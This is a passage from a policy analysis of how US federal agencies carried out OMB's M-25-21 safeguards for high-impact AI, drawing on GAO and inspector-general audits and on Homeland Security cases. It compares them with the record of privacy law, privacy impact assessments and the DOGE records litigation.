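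Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, suggests a different test. She told FedScoop that most risky AI informs a person, so it can be very hard to tell whether the AI is a principal basis for a decision, but much easier to tell whether it is part of the decision process at all. Her test would be harder to evade, but it would also cover many harmless tools, including software that only sorts documents for a caseworker. The European Union's AI Act exempts some tools of that kind from its high-risk category. If OMB adopted Friedler's test, it would probably need lighter safeguards for tools with a small role, or agencies would use their limited testing staff on software that rarely changes anyone's outcome.

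## Waivers, pilots and missed deadlines

An agency that keeps the high-impact label on a tool must put all seven minimum practices in place or stop using the tool. It can still run the tool with fewer than seven if its Chief AI Officer waives a practice or certifies the tool as a pilot. It can also choose an undemanding reviewer, or leave the work unfinished and wait to see whether anyone objects.

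### Permission to skip a safeguard

A waiver takes the most paperwork. The Chief AI Officer must personally conclude, from a written risk assessment, that the safeguard would do more harm than good or delay essential work too much. The first ground might cover a hospital alarm that works well but that staff would have to switch off during months of testing. The second is broader because the agency judges which of its operations are critical and how much delay it can accept.

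Besides the 30-day report and the yearly recertification, OMB requires the officer to reassess a waiver if the conditions of use change significantly. An agency with no waivers must say so publicly.

Pilots face fewer requirements. They must be limited in scale and duration, let people opt out when possible, and be certified by the agency's Chief AI Officer. But OMB set no maximum number of users or months, and it does not require agencies to report pilots to OMB or publish the certifications.

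The exemption is useful because staff learn things from a small trial that they cannot learn in a laboratory, and a faulty tool does less harm to fifty volunteers than to everyone. Volunteers are hard to find in law enforcement, though, because a driver cannot opt out of a camera that reads license plates.

Independent review can also be a weak check, because OMB's rule excludes the tool's developers but not a colleague in the office that asked for it. The reviewer's comments go to the official who accepts the risk, and that official can sign despite them. OMB encourages agencies to choose an official who is accountable for the results the tool is meant to produce. Such a person has reason to worry about the tool failing, but also about missing a target because it launched late. Langevin notes that under the 2024 rules the independent evaluation came from the Chief AI Officer or an advisory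 board.

| Way to run a high-impact tool without every practice | Who decides | What outsiders learn | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | The Chief AI Officer, who cannot delegate it | OMB gets a report within 30 days, and the public gets a summary | After a year, unless the officer recertifies it |
| Pilot | The Chief AI Officer certifies it | Whatever the agency puts in its inventory | OMB set no date |
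| Unfinished safeguards | Nobody has to decide | Blank or "in progress" answers in the inventory | April 3, 2026, if the agency obeys the rule |

An official in a hurry has little reason to request a waiver when a pilot is easier and a downgrade requires only written notice. A small number of waivers is therefore poor evidence that agencies are complying.

The number of waivers is small. In its April 2026 survey, FedScoop found that most agencies did not mention waivers and that a few listed them as an option they had never used. The one waiver it describes came from the Energy Department, whose Chief AI Officer waived the independent review of a tool that helps staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory find lessons in past documents. But the department had classified the tool as not high-impact, so it needed no waiver, and a contractor runs Los Alamos, so M-25-21 may not have applied at all.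 The department seems to have issued the waiver more out of excessive caution than to avoid the rules.

Agencies' plans are not much more informative. In two of the four compliance plans that Langevin compared, the Labor Department and the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency say they expect no waivers. She lists existing waivers at Homeland Security and the General Services Administration as "undisclosed."

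### The April 2026 deadline

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the April 3 deadline and compared their answers with the inventories they had posted.

| Agency | What FedScoop found in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in nine fields about safeguards for each of 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired or moved back to pre-deployment four others |
| Labor | Reported all practices in place for its one high-impact tool, which removes personal information from records |
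| NASA | Said its one high-impact tool had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed monitoring still in progress and no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one tool that had been a pilot; its other two had some safeguards but no information about appeals |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Had not met all the requirements for its one deployed high-impact tool |
| General Services Administration | Said it had not had to stop any tool, but its inventory gave no risk levels |
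| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | Had identified no high-impact uses |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Posted no updated inventory and did not reply |

Veterans Affairs had by far the most work to do and appears to have done it. Its tools include software that helps clinicians review colonoscopies and breast exams. Pulling back four tools is also what OMB's rule was supposed to achieve. But a filled-in field shows only that someone answered the question, and more than half of the department's 215 high-impact uses were not yet deployed, so their safeguards were not yet due.

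The silence of Homeland Security and Justice matters because the two departments hold 169 of the 445 uses (38 percent) that agencies labeled high-impact for 2025, including most of those in law enforcement. When the deadline passed, the public could not tell whether either department had finished the safeguards for any of these uses.

FedScoop's survey is limited because it relied on spokespeople and the agencies' own inventory entries, and the article describes only 15 of the 28 agencies. The inventories are still worth having, since NASA's published entry conflicted with its spokesperson's assurance.

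Government shutdowns may partly explain why Homeland Security missed the deadline. By the time of the survey, a partial shutdown had restricted its work for more than 50 days, on top of a 43-day shutdown in 2025. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that this did not excuse the department, because everyone knew the deadline was coming. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024. Even if the department lost three full months to the shutdowns, it had about two years to prepare.

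### Homeland Security from January to July 2026

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that immigration agents use to identify people in the field. It sends facial images, fingerprints and photographs of identity documents to Customs and Border Protection's matching systems. ICE began using it on May 20, 2025, less than seven weeks after OMB issued M-25-21.

In January 2026, Homeland Security listed the app as high-impact and in use. FedScoop reported that ICE was still working on the impact assessment and had not identified the app's potential effects. ICE also had not finished its monitoring protocols or established a fail-safe or a way for people to contest a match.

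M-25-21 requires an impact assessment before an agency deploys a high-impact tool, but it gave agencies a year to document that the required practices were in place. Homeland Security could argue that this grace period covered Mobile Fortify, and that agents could therefore lawfully use the app for more than ten months without an assessment. A grace period made sense for tools already running in April 2025, because switching them off at once might have disrupted services, but ICE could have tested a new app before giving it to agents.

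In a June 2026 update to the inventory, the response to the monitoring question was "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." The update included no results or error rate, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). ICE's entry also stated that ICE does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models. OMB expects an agency in that position to test the models from outside. Customs may have tested the models for both agencies, but ICE would still need to know how often they make errors on photographs that agents take hurriedly on the street.

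If the safeguards were incomplete on April 3, ICE should have stopped using the app that day. Homeland Security published nothing at the time, so outsiders don't know when ICE finished them. Anex-Ries raised the same question about all the tools whose safeguards first appeared in the department's July update.

#### The license plate tool

In the July update, ICE instead moved a tool called "License Plate Capture and Analysis" back to pilot status, which exempts it from meeting the minimum practices in full. The department had earlier said that the tool became operational in September 2025. FedScoop found that ICE gave no reason for the change and deleted its answers about safeguards. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, conceded that the deleted answers had all read "in-progress."

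ICE may have cut the tool back to a small trial, in which case the rule did some good, because fewer drivers face an untested system. Or it may have changed only the label. OMB wrote the exemption for "proposed" uses, an odd description of a tool that had been running for about ten months. A real pilot must also apply practicable safeguards, and deleting the answers removed the only public record of what those might be.

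The department used the word "pilot" loosely even before the deadline. The January inventory listed a Coast Guard tool for spotting people in distress in the water as a pilot, although it had been operational since September 2024. Another ICE tool, which translates speech in real time during immigration interviews, was listed in January as not yet deployed, but the July entry gave its start date as June 2025. Bowman praised the July entry for naming the vendor, the risks and the steps taken to reduce them, but objected that ICE had used the tool for a year before the public inventory listed it as in use.

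#### Tools that Homeland Security retired

Agencies did stop using some tools. ICE retired its "Hurricane Score," which rated people living in the community during their immigration cases from one to five, with higher scores for those who seemed more likely to flee. ICE had used it since February 2019, through two sets of OMB rules. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that it had not helped officers as intended, and noted that similar predictive models had caused major controversy in other countries.

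M-25-21 requires agencies to retire tools that cannot meet its safeguards, so ICE's retirement of Hurricane Score may be the rule's clearest success at Homeland Security. But ICE may have dropped a poor product for its own reasons. The Coast Guard retired its rescue tool in the same period, and if it did so because of the paperwork, people lost at sea may be worse off. The public record does not show why either tool was retired.

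### Who checks

Courts can seldom review these decisions, so OMB is the main outside office that can correct them. M-25-21 lets it ask agencies to show their compliance through periodic reviews, the yearly inventory or a direct request. FedScoop's articles on the deadline and on Homeland Security's update mention no case in which OMB told an agency to stop using a tool, though it may have done so privately. Most of what the public knows comes from audits by agencies' inspectors general, who work inside an agency but independently of its managers, and by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress.

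#### The Small Business Administration

In September 2026, the inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA) published an advisory on the agency's progress with OMB's instructions. According to *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026), the agency had not finished its AI strategy or generative AI policy and had not convened its AI governance board. It also had no process for identifying high-impact uses, so the absence of any from its inventory is much less reassuring.

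The inspector general singled out a pilot that looks for fraud in pandemic-era loans. SBA had signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir for it in January 2026. The inspector general believed the tool met OMB's definition of high-impact, but SBA's managers disagreed, even though it could flag loans as fraudulent.

OMB lists detecting fraud in government services among its presumed categories, and a borrower who comes under investigation because of a flag has suffered a significant effect. SBA could reasonably argue that a flag only determines which file investigators open first, but an official would have to rebut the presumption in writing. According to the advisory, the managers relied on the classification, not on the pilot exemption. That exemption would be hard to claim now because SBA (2026) announced in July that it was formalizing the pilot and deploying Palantir's software to help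 identify, investigate and prosecute fraud.

The fraud tool was also missing from SBA's inventory. OMB lets agencies certify some common commercial AI products in bulk instead of listing each use, but every high-impact use needs its own entry. The high-impact label therefore affects both whether the public hears of a tool and which safeguards it gets. Since the contract dates from January 2026, SBA might also argue that the tool belongs in the next yearly inventory.

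SBA agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations. One is to develop a better process for identifying high-impact uses, but none is to relabel the fraud tool, so the disagreement could last until SBA applies the new process. The advisory covers governance and classification and does not establish how often the software flags honest borrowers.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an earlier audit of AI in small business programs published in May, found that SBA had paused all its AI in March 2025 to review its policies. The pause was still in force as of April 2026, except for seven projects at or before the pilot stage. SBA published its first AI inventory in March 2026, although the requirements date from 2020. Officials could not say why they had published none before, citing missing records and turnover among the staff responsible. GAO recommended written procedures,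 and later in May a House committee advanced a bill that would require SBA to report on its AI every year.

#### GAO and the Homeland Security inventory

In February 2026, GAO found that the inventory Homeland Security had posted the month before contained the required information. GAO did not examine the systems' accuracy or effects, according to EconoTimes.

An inventory can be complete even if the safeguards it describes are unfinished. Mobile Fortify's entry listed much of the work as unfinished, which is a valid answer. A check for missing information also can't catch false information. The translation tool had an entry, but it listed the tool at the wrong stage.

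GAO has sometimes looked more deeply, as in 2024, when it examined the Department of Homeland Security's list of AI uses for cybersecurity. Officials told GAO that one of the two entries was not AI, and the department admitted that it did not check whether listed uses were correctly described as AI. GAO compared the other tool with 11 practices from its own AI accountability framework and found that the department had implemented only some of them. This kind of audit is more useful, but this one covered a single tool, and the department reported 238 AI uses for 2025.

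The February finding marks some progress in reporting. In a 2023 review of the 23 largest civilian agencies, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies and told 15 agencies to correct their inventories. In February 2025, Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the department had initially left 66 AI uses, including ICE's facial recognition, out of its mandatory reporting, according to Nextgov. Those uses were on an internal list, and the department had recorded no formal justification for leaving them out.

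Rachel Levinson-Waldman and Eoghan Stafford argued in *Just Security* in October 2026 that the inventory still does not tell the public enough to judge the risks of particular systems. GAO's finding is consistent with their argument, because it concerns whether the department answered OMB's questions, while they object to what those questions leave out.

#### Ten uses at the Defense Department

The Defense Department does not have to list its individual AI uses, so GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report on the department's program for responsible AI, is one of the few public sources on them. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the military services, Cyber Command and two intelligence agencies, and asked each about one use. The uses ranged from automatic target recognition to AI agents.

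EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that seven respondents said someone would continuously monitor their system's outputs after deployment, while three did not know. Six had identified operational risks and four had not. Four said that none of their system's requirements matched the department's own tenets for responsible AI. But nine of the ten had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and all had taken at least one governance step.

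These numbers cannot support an estimate for the whole department. Officials counted 378 uses in February 2026 and thought the true total was higher, so GAO saw fewer than 3 percent of them. GAO warned that its sample does not represent the rest. Respondents also described their own systems, and GAO sent out the survey in the summer of 2025, long before OMB's deadline. The program has its own standards, separate from M-25-21, and some of the uses may be national security systems that the memorandum does not cover. Still, the survey shows that some offices running military AI could not say whether anyone would monitor it.

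GAO's findings about the central office are firmer. The council that coordinates responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), officials in four parts of the department said they ran into problems during the gap that the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, had trouble getting information about other services' practices while building its own oversight. The council has resumed meeting but still has no charter, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

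The office that runs the program had filled only three of its ten authorized positions as of February 2026, as *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also reported. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still unfinished. The department accepted GAO's recommendations to write a charter and address the staffing.

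### Unwilling or unable

A tool may lack safeguards because the agency did not want them or because it lacked the people to produce them. More staff would help only in the second case.

Stanford researchers have studied the problem since 2022, when they found "weak and inconsistent implementation" of the AI rules that agencies then had to follow. Langevin cites 2023 figures showing that researchers could verify fewer than 40 percent of the required actions and that nearly half of agencies had published no inventory although they demonstrably used machine learning. Those rules came from the first Trump administration and the Congress of 2020, and the failures continued under President Biden, so appointees of both parties fell short.

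A second study, *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025), examined the early results of M-24-10 by searching the public records of 266 agencies up to October 2024 and interviewing Chief AI Officers. It found a large improvement. Of 35 large agencies, 30 had published a compliance plan or a statement about their AI use, while only 5 of 40 agencies had published the plans that a 2019 executive order called for. The two groups of agencies differ, but probably not by enough to explain the increase. A likelier cause is that the White House was by then following its AI deadlines closely. Smaller agencies lagged, and only 55 of all 266 had published a plan or a statement.

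The study also supports agencies that say they are unable to comply. Of the 42 that filed compliance plans, 28 described barriers to responsible use, most often a lack of money, skilled staff or technical infrastructure. Of the publicly named Chief AI Officers, 89 percent already held another senior post, such as chief information officer. About two-thirds of agencies had asked Congress for no AI funding for 2025. The others, excluding the Defense Department, asked for an average of $270,000 for their Chief AI Officers' offices, which might pay for two specialists.

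Wang and colleagues measured whether agencies published plans, though, and an agency can publish a plan and do little to carry it out. Agencies also reported their own barriers, and few would have written that they found the safeguards a nuisance.

Staffing probably got worse after that study. Langevin reports that 317,000 federal workers left the government in 2025, but doesn't say how many were AI specialists. Many of the AI specialists recruited by the Biden administration were still on probation, which made them easier to dismiss. The government also cut whole digital teams, including 18F at the General Services Administration and Homeland Security's AI Corps. Langevin writes that it is now hard to tell how much AI expertise remains or where it is.

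Safeguards also need lawyers and privacy officers. Homeland Security's inspector general found that the department's privacy and civil rights offices lacked enough resources to oversee AI, according to Biometric Update's *DHS's compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*. The privacy office had no formal process for prioritizing compliance reviews or checking that they were completed.

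Shortages do not explain the results very well, however. Veterans Affairs told GAO in 2025 that it struggled to hire AI staff, fund technical resources and comply with federal policy, but it later filled in the safeguard fields for 90 tools. NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency each had one deployed high-impact tool and did not finish. Experience may explain part of the difference, because an agency that has assessed 89 tools knows how to assess the next one. But NASA and the EPA employ many scientists and engineers, and each should have been able to complete a single impact assessment.

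The gaps in appeals fit a shortage of data scientists less well than they fit Biber's prediction that agencies neglect duties that slow their main work. Testing and monitoring need people who understand the models, while an appeal mainly needs a form and an official who can reverse the decision. The State Department had some safeguards for both of its remaining tools but no information about appeals for either. Mobile Fortify had no appeal process in January, and the Transportation Security Administration later marked appeals as not applicable to its new screening tool. The evidence is thin because it comes from a handful of tools, and NASA and ICE were also missing monitoring, which does take expertise.

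Money was available in some of the places where safeguards lagged. The Defense Department requested $435 million for its chief AI office in 2025, and that office later had three of its ten responsible AI positions filled. The request covered far more than safeguards, and Congress may not have granted all of it, but seven more salaries would have been a tiny part of the request. ICE added 25 AI uses between July 2025 and January 2026 while Mobile Fortify's impact assessment remained unfinished. ICE may have been short of testers, since buying a tool from a vendor takes different skills from testing one, but it chose to keep launching tools faster than it could assess them.

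Under M-25-21, an agency cannot easily excuse missing safeguards by saying it was unable to complete them, because it can always stop using the tool. If stopping would seriously damage the agency's work, its Chief AI Officer can issue a waiver on the second ground. A truly overstretched agency would probably have a few waivers on file, each with a reason, a report to OMB and a renewal date. FedScoop found one waiver, for a document search tool that did not need it.

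## Privacy rules inside government since 1974

Federal privacy law is the closest precedent for M-25-21, and it is half a century older. Congress wrote one set of rules for the personal records that agencies keep, OMB explains the rules, and each agency applies them to its own files. If agencies apply shared rules more evenly with practice, the way they have applied privacy law since 1974 should show it.

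### How the Privacy Act works

Congress passed the Privacy Act at the end of 1974, the year President Nixon resigned. The FBI had built files on hundreds of thousands of Americans, and Nixon's White House had used tax records against its political enemies. The Act lets people see and correct the records agencies hold about them. It also bars agencies from keeping secret databases, so an agency that sets up a "system of records" must publish a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, describing the records, the people they cover and how the agency will use them.

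An agency may not share a person's record with anyone else, including another agency, without that person's written consent, unless one of twelve exceptions applies. Most are fairly specific. Those listed in *Toward A 21st Century Framework for Federal Government Privacy Policy* (2009), by the Information Security and Privacy Advisory Board, a federal expert panel, include sharing with the Census Bureau, with GAO for its audits, and under a court order. An agency's own staff can also see a record if they need it for their duties.

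The Act covers only records that an agency retrieves by a person's name, number or other identifier, a rule that suited filing cabinets. In 1977, a commission that Congress created to study the law pointed out that the Veterans Administration could search its files by psychiatric diagnosis. The Act did not apply to such a search, even if it produced a list of named patients. As Peter Swire explained in *State of Federal Privacy and Data Security Law*, his 2012 testimony to the Senate, data mining has greatly widened this gap, because software that sifts records for suspicious patterns does not start from a name. Courts have held that the Act does not apply if an agency could look people up by name but does not regularly do so. Coverage therefore depends on how staff use a system, as it does with OMB's "principal basis."

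### Agencies' own grounds for sharing

The broadest exception lets an agency disclose a record for a "routine use," meaning a purpose compatible with the one for which it collected the record. Each agency writes its own list of routine uses. It must publish the list and give the public 30 days to comment, but it doesn't need anyone's approval.

Some of these lists are very broad. OPM's notice for general personnel records covers employees throughout the government. It allows disclosure to any federal, state or local agency responsible for enforcing a law if the record suggests a civil or criminal violation. The Naval Investigative Service, which investigated crimes in the Navy and Marine Corps, published a routine use that allowed disclosure to "federal regulatory agencies with investigative units." It then sent its file on a Marine reservist, Jimmie Britt, to his civilian employer, the immigration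 service.

Britt sued, and in *Britt v. Naval Investigative Service* (1989) a federal appeals court in Philadelphia sided with him on the meaning of "compatible." It required a "meaningful degree of convergence" between an agency's reason for collecting information and its reason for disclosing it. Four years later, in a dispute over whether the Postal Service could give employees' details to their union, the appeals court in Washington read the word much more loosely, requiring only that the two purposes not conflict. An agency's published list therefore does not settle whether a disclosure is legal, and the test a judge applies depends on where the case is heard.

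The 1977 commission had already found the exception unclear and reported that agencies were using it in unintended and poorly disclosed ways. Congress never passed the commission's recommendations, and OMB did not adopt them in its guidance. OMB published detailed instructions on the Act in 1975, but no administration had systematically updated them by 2009, according to the Information Security and Privacy Advisory Board.

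#### Computer matching

Also in 1977, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare compared lists of welfare recipients with federal payroll records to find employees who were wrongly collecting benefits. The Civil Service Commission's lawyer first objected that the government had collected the payroll records for purposes other than detecting welfare fraud, but the commission later released them as a routine use. Other agencies ran similar comparisons, and an innocent person could lose benefits because two lists contained the same name.

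Congress responded with the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988. Agencies that match records to check eligibility for benefits must now sign a written agreement that justifies the match and limits how long they keep the data. They must also publish a notice of the program, send the agreement to Congress, and let people dispute the results before the agency acts on them.

The 1988 Act did not change the definition of routine use but added procedures, including review by a Data Integrity Board in each agency, made up of that agency's own senior officials. GAO concluded in 1993 that the Act had done little to improve agencies' decisions about matching. The right to dispute a match is more valuable than board review because it does not depend on officials' willingness to say no to colleagues. M-25-21 does not guarantee a similar right.

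### Privacy impact assessments

The E-Government Act of 2002 added a requirement that agencies write a privacy impact assessment, which closely resembles M-25-21's AI impact assessment, before they buy or build a system that handles identifiable personal information. The assessment covers what the agency will collect and why, who will receive the information, what choice people have, and how the agency will protect the data. The chief information officer or an equivalent official reviews it, and the agency must publish it if practicable. The requirement applies whether or not staff search the system by name, so it covers many systems that the Privacy Act does not.

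OMB issued its guidance in September 2003, five months after agencies were supposed to start. The guidance also requires an agency to identify specific threats to privacy, discuss alternatives, explain its final design, and state what it changed because of the assessment. The agency must submit the assessment to OMB with its budget request.

By 2006, results varied widely among agencies. *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008) collects the figures that agencies reported to OMB. The table converts them into the share of covered systems that had a complete, current assessment.

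| Agency | Covered systems with an assessment, 2006 |
|---|---|
| Housing and Urban Development | 254% |
| State | 151% |
| Agriculture | 127% |
| Transportation | 83% |
| Office of Personnel Management | 57% |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 50% |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 48% |
| Defense | 37% |
| Homeland Security | 24% |
| All agencies | 84% |

Three departments reported more than 100 percent because they used the terms differently. Their figures inflate the government-wide average, so the true share was probably below 84 percent. As with high-impact AI, each agency decided how many of its systems to include in the denominator.

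### One technology, two assessments

Bamberger and Mulligan also looked at the quality of assessments by comparing two programs that used radio-frequency identification (RFID) chips, which transmit data to a reader without touching it. In the mid-2000s, the State Department planned to put the chips in American passports, and the Department of Homeland Security, under its US-VISIT program, planned to put them in the forms that foreign visitors carried across land borders.

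The State Department's chip would hold the information printed on the passport's data page and a digital photo. The obvious danger was "skimming," in which a stranger with a reader picks up the data without the traveler noticing. A thief or terrorist could use skimming to pick out Americans in a crowd. Internal documents show that officials were discussing skimming by January 2003, but the published assessment was less than two pages long and did not mention RFID or any privacy risk. The department did not order tests of the chip's vulnerability until February 2005, several months after finishing the assessment. That same month it proposed the passport rule without encryption, reasoning that anyone who opened a passport could already read the same information.

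After public criticism, the department added encryption, shielding in the passport's cover, and a code that limits access to authorized readers. The rollout slipped by a year. The department never seriously considered whether a wireless chip was the right choice, a question an assessment is supposed to raise early.

Homeland Security's assessments of US-VISIT were eight and thirty-three pages long. They described how data would move through the system and charted the threats and remedies. The border chip would carry only an identification number, and a database would hold the personal details. The department's privacy chief met with privacy and immigration groups, whose concerns influenced later assessments and the system's design. The Center for Democracy & Technology, which had criticized other federal assessments, called this one a model for security programs. Senator Joseph Lieberman,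 who wrote the E-Government Act, objected that the department had done the assessment too late.

The department had less legal reason to do this work than the State Department did, because OMB let agencies choose whether to assess systems that hold information about foreigners. It dropped the border chips in 2007 after tests found them unreliable and GAO noted that they could not show whether the person leaving was the one who had entered. Bamberger and Mulligan believe that the assessment and the scrutiny it attracted made these problems easier to see.

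#### What might explain the difference

The first of Bamberger and Mulligan's three explanations is the status of the person in charge of privacy. Congress had required Homeland Security to appoint a senior privacy official, the first such post created by statute. Nuala O'Connor Kelly, who held it, reported directly to the secretary and kept both the department and the White House from editing her office's assessments. At the State Department, privacy was one of many duties of the assistant secretary for administration, a post that was vacant for more than a year starting in 2005.

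They also point to Kelly's staff, which included lawyers and technologists with experience in privacy work. She placed privacy officers inside the department's operating divisions, including US-VISIT, so they could influence a system while its designers were still making choices. Finally, Kelly persuaded the secretary to create an outside committee of privacy and security experts, and program managers had to explain themselves to it.

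The comparison can't separate these explanations, because Homeland Security had all three advantages and the State Department had none. Homeland Security was also a new department without settled habits, which may have made it easier for a privacy office to gain influence. The evidence for the committee's effect is the weakest. Both assessments that Bamberger and Mulligan describe date from 2004, but the department did not announce the committee's first members until February 2005. The committee can't have improved those two documents, though it may have improved the later review of the program.

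The department's overall record was much worse than its work on US-VISIT. In 2006 it reported assessments for only 24 percent of its covered systems, while the State Department reported 151 percent. These figures alone would have suggested that the State Department took privacy more seriously. Kelly had left by then, and after a ten-month vacancy the department chose a successor with less experience in privacy policy. But her departure can't fully explain the poor record, since GAO found that the department had failed to assess a large data-mining tool called ADVISE. A strong privacy office could produce an excellent assessment for one prominent program and still miss many others.

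Bamberger and Mulligan present their conclusions as tentative, and they worried that good assessments depended on Kelly personally. But in 2012, about seven years after Kelly left, Swire told the Senate that Homeland Security had done a "notably good job," which he attributed largely to its privacy chiefs, while other agencies' assessments were more superficial. The post, which Congress created, seems to have survived changes of personnel better than Bamberger and Mulligan feared, although the department's inspector general has since found its privacy office short of resources for overseeing AI.

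### Weak leadership at the center

GAO's *Privacy* (2006), testimony to Congress, reported similar unevenness across the government. Agencies were generally good at publishing notices under the Privacy Act but worse at making sure that information was accurate and complete before giving it to outside organizations. Officials blamed unclear guidance, poor training and the low priority of the work. Of the five data-mining projects GAO examined, three had privacy impact assessments, and none of those assessments fully met OMB's requirements. Few of the offices that bought personal data from commercial brokers had assessed those programs, often because officials did not think they had to.

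This fits Biber's account of secondary duties, since it is easy to count notices but not accurate data. But some of the confusion was OMB's fault, because officials had asked for help applying a 1974 law to electronic records and received little.

In 1999 the Clinton administration appointed Swire as chief counselor for privacy at OMB. When a survey that year found that many agency websites had no privacy policy, his office defined an acceptable policy and made sure agencies posted one. He also worked on agencies' draft testimony and regulations before the White House approved them, while plans were still easy to change. President George W. Bush did not fill the post. According to Bamberger and Mulligan, OMB left privacy to a policy analyst who had little power to challenge agencies.

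Swire told the Senate in 2012 that he was still the only person who had ever held government-wide responsibility for privacy policy. He was urging Congress to make the job permanent, so he had reason to emphasize its value. A missing website policy is also much easier to spot and fix than a careless risk assessment. But the history supports his view that a post which exists only at a president's discretion can disappear under the next president. In 2016 President Obama created a Federal Privacy Council, which brings agencies' privacy officials together but does not approve their decisions.

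Swire also suggested that OMB put every agency's privacy assessments on one website so that people could compare them. OMB's combined inventory now does something similar for AI uses, though it contains short answers rather than the assessments.

### Suing for the assessments

OMB put little pressure on agencies, so outside groups tried the courts, though Bamberger and Mulligan knew of no lawsuit challenging a privacy impact assessment as of 2008. They contrasted this with the National Environmental Policy Act. In their account, agencies at first resisted writing environmental studies, then improved after judges began to halt projects and the Council on Environmental Quality issued detailed instructions. Biber gives the council less credit.

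The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, has done more than anyone to test the privacy version in court. In an early case, a federal judge ruled in 2006 that the Transportation Security Administration could withhold draft assessments of a passenger-screening system because they were part of the agency's internal deliberations. Outsiders therefore could not see an assessment while it might still affect the design.

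EPIC had more success after the decisions were made. Its Freedom of Information Act suits produced unpublished FBI assessments of facial recognition and revealed that the Drug Enforcement Administration had written none for its license plate reader program, according to EPIC's *Privacy Impact Assessments*. EPIC also sued to stop programs that had no assessment. In 2017 a presidential commission on election integrity suspended its collection of state voter data after EPIC sued, and later deleted the data. EPIC reports that another suit blocked a Homeland Security system for monitoring journalists.

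The courts, however, have not accepted that a group like EPIC can enforce the duty. In the election commission case, the appeals court in Washington ruled in December 2017 that EPIC lacked standing. Congress required the assessments to protect individuals' privacy, the court reasoned, so an organization that merely wanted to read one had not suffered the harm Congress meant to prevent. The same court ordered the dismissal of EPIC's suit over the 2020 census in 2019. EPIC notes that the Census Bureau later withdrew the citizenship question at issue, but that followed a Supreme Court ruling in a different case. EPIC's suits have exposed missing assessments and sometimes embarrassed agencies into stopping, but an agency willing to wait out the lawsuit may never have to write an assessment.

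### The dispute over DOGE's access to records

The Privacy Act's hardest recent test began on January 20, 2025, when President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to modernize federal technology and cut costs. He ordered agency heads to give DOGE staff prompt access to all unclassified records and computer systems. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) gave them access to databases that hold records on tens of millions of current, former and aspiring federal workers.

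Workers and their unions sued in February 2025, and in October 2026 Judge Denise Cote ruled that OPM had broken the law (FedScoop, *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules*, 2026). She found that the government had given no credible reason why DOGE's staff needed personal information to modernize OPM's systems when earlier modernization projects had not needed it. *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* (Trujillo, 2026), an account by one of the workers' lawyers, reports that OPM violated the Privacy Act's limits on disclosure and its requirement to keep records secure.

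The workers won twenty months after they sued. By then, many of DOGE's staff had left the government, and Cote has yet to decide on a remedy. She had issued a preliminary order against OPM in June 2025. The same month, in a separate case, the Supreme Court let DOGE's staff use Social Security records while that lawsuit continued. The Maryland judge in that case later allowed an inquiry into whether DOGE had ignored her earlier orders to stop, according to Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says*.

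#### What the Privacy Act's right to sue is worth

The Privacy Act lets people sue for a court order to see or correct their own records. For other violations by an agency, they can sue only for damages, and only if the violation was intentional or willful and caused them an actual loss.

*FAA v. Cooper* (2012) shows how limited the Privacy Act's remedies can be. Stanmore Cooper, a pilot, had hidden his HIV infection from the Federal Aviation Administration but disclosed it to the Social Security Administration when he applied for disability benefits. Investigators found him by comparing the two agencies' records. A trial court concluded that the government had violated the Act, but Cooper claimed only emotional distress, and the Supreme Court held that the Act allows damages only for financial harm.

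The OPM workers wanted a court to stop the access, but the Privacy Act's own remedies do not clearly allow that. They succeeded under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside agency action that violates another law, in this case the Privacy Act. Other federal employees have brought a proposed class action in Washington, and the judge has let it proceed, according to Law360's *DOGE Data-Privacy Suit Survives Reconsideration Bid*.

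#### Agencies that would not answer GAO

Auditors had even more difficulty than the plaintiffs. GAO spent 18 months reviewing DOGE's access to computer systems at six agencies. Four of the agencies reported that DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems, some with personal information, but GAO could not establish how much the teams could see or change (*DOGE*, 2026). The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not answer GAO's questions about access.

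Agencies gave different reasons for withholding records from GAO, according to FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (2026). The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's general counsel argued that GAO had no authority to audit at the request of a congressional committee's senior minority member. Three agencies cited pending lawsuits or the nature of the information. GAO replied that it still had a legal right to the records and had routinely received similar information from agencies. The Privacy Act also allows agencies to share the records, because one of its twelve exceptions covers GAO.

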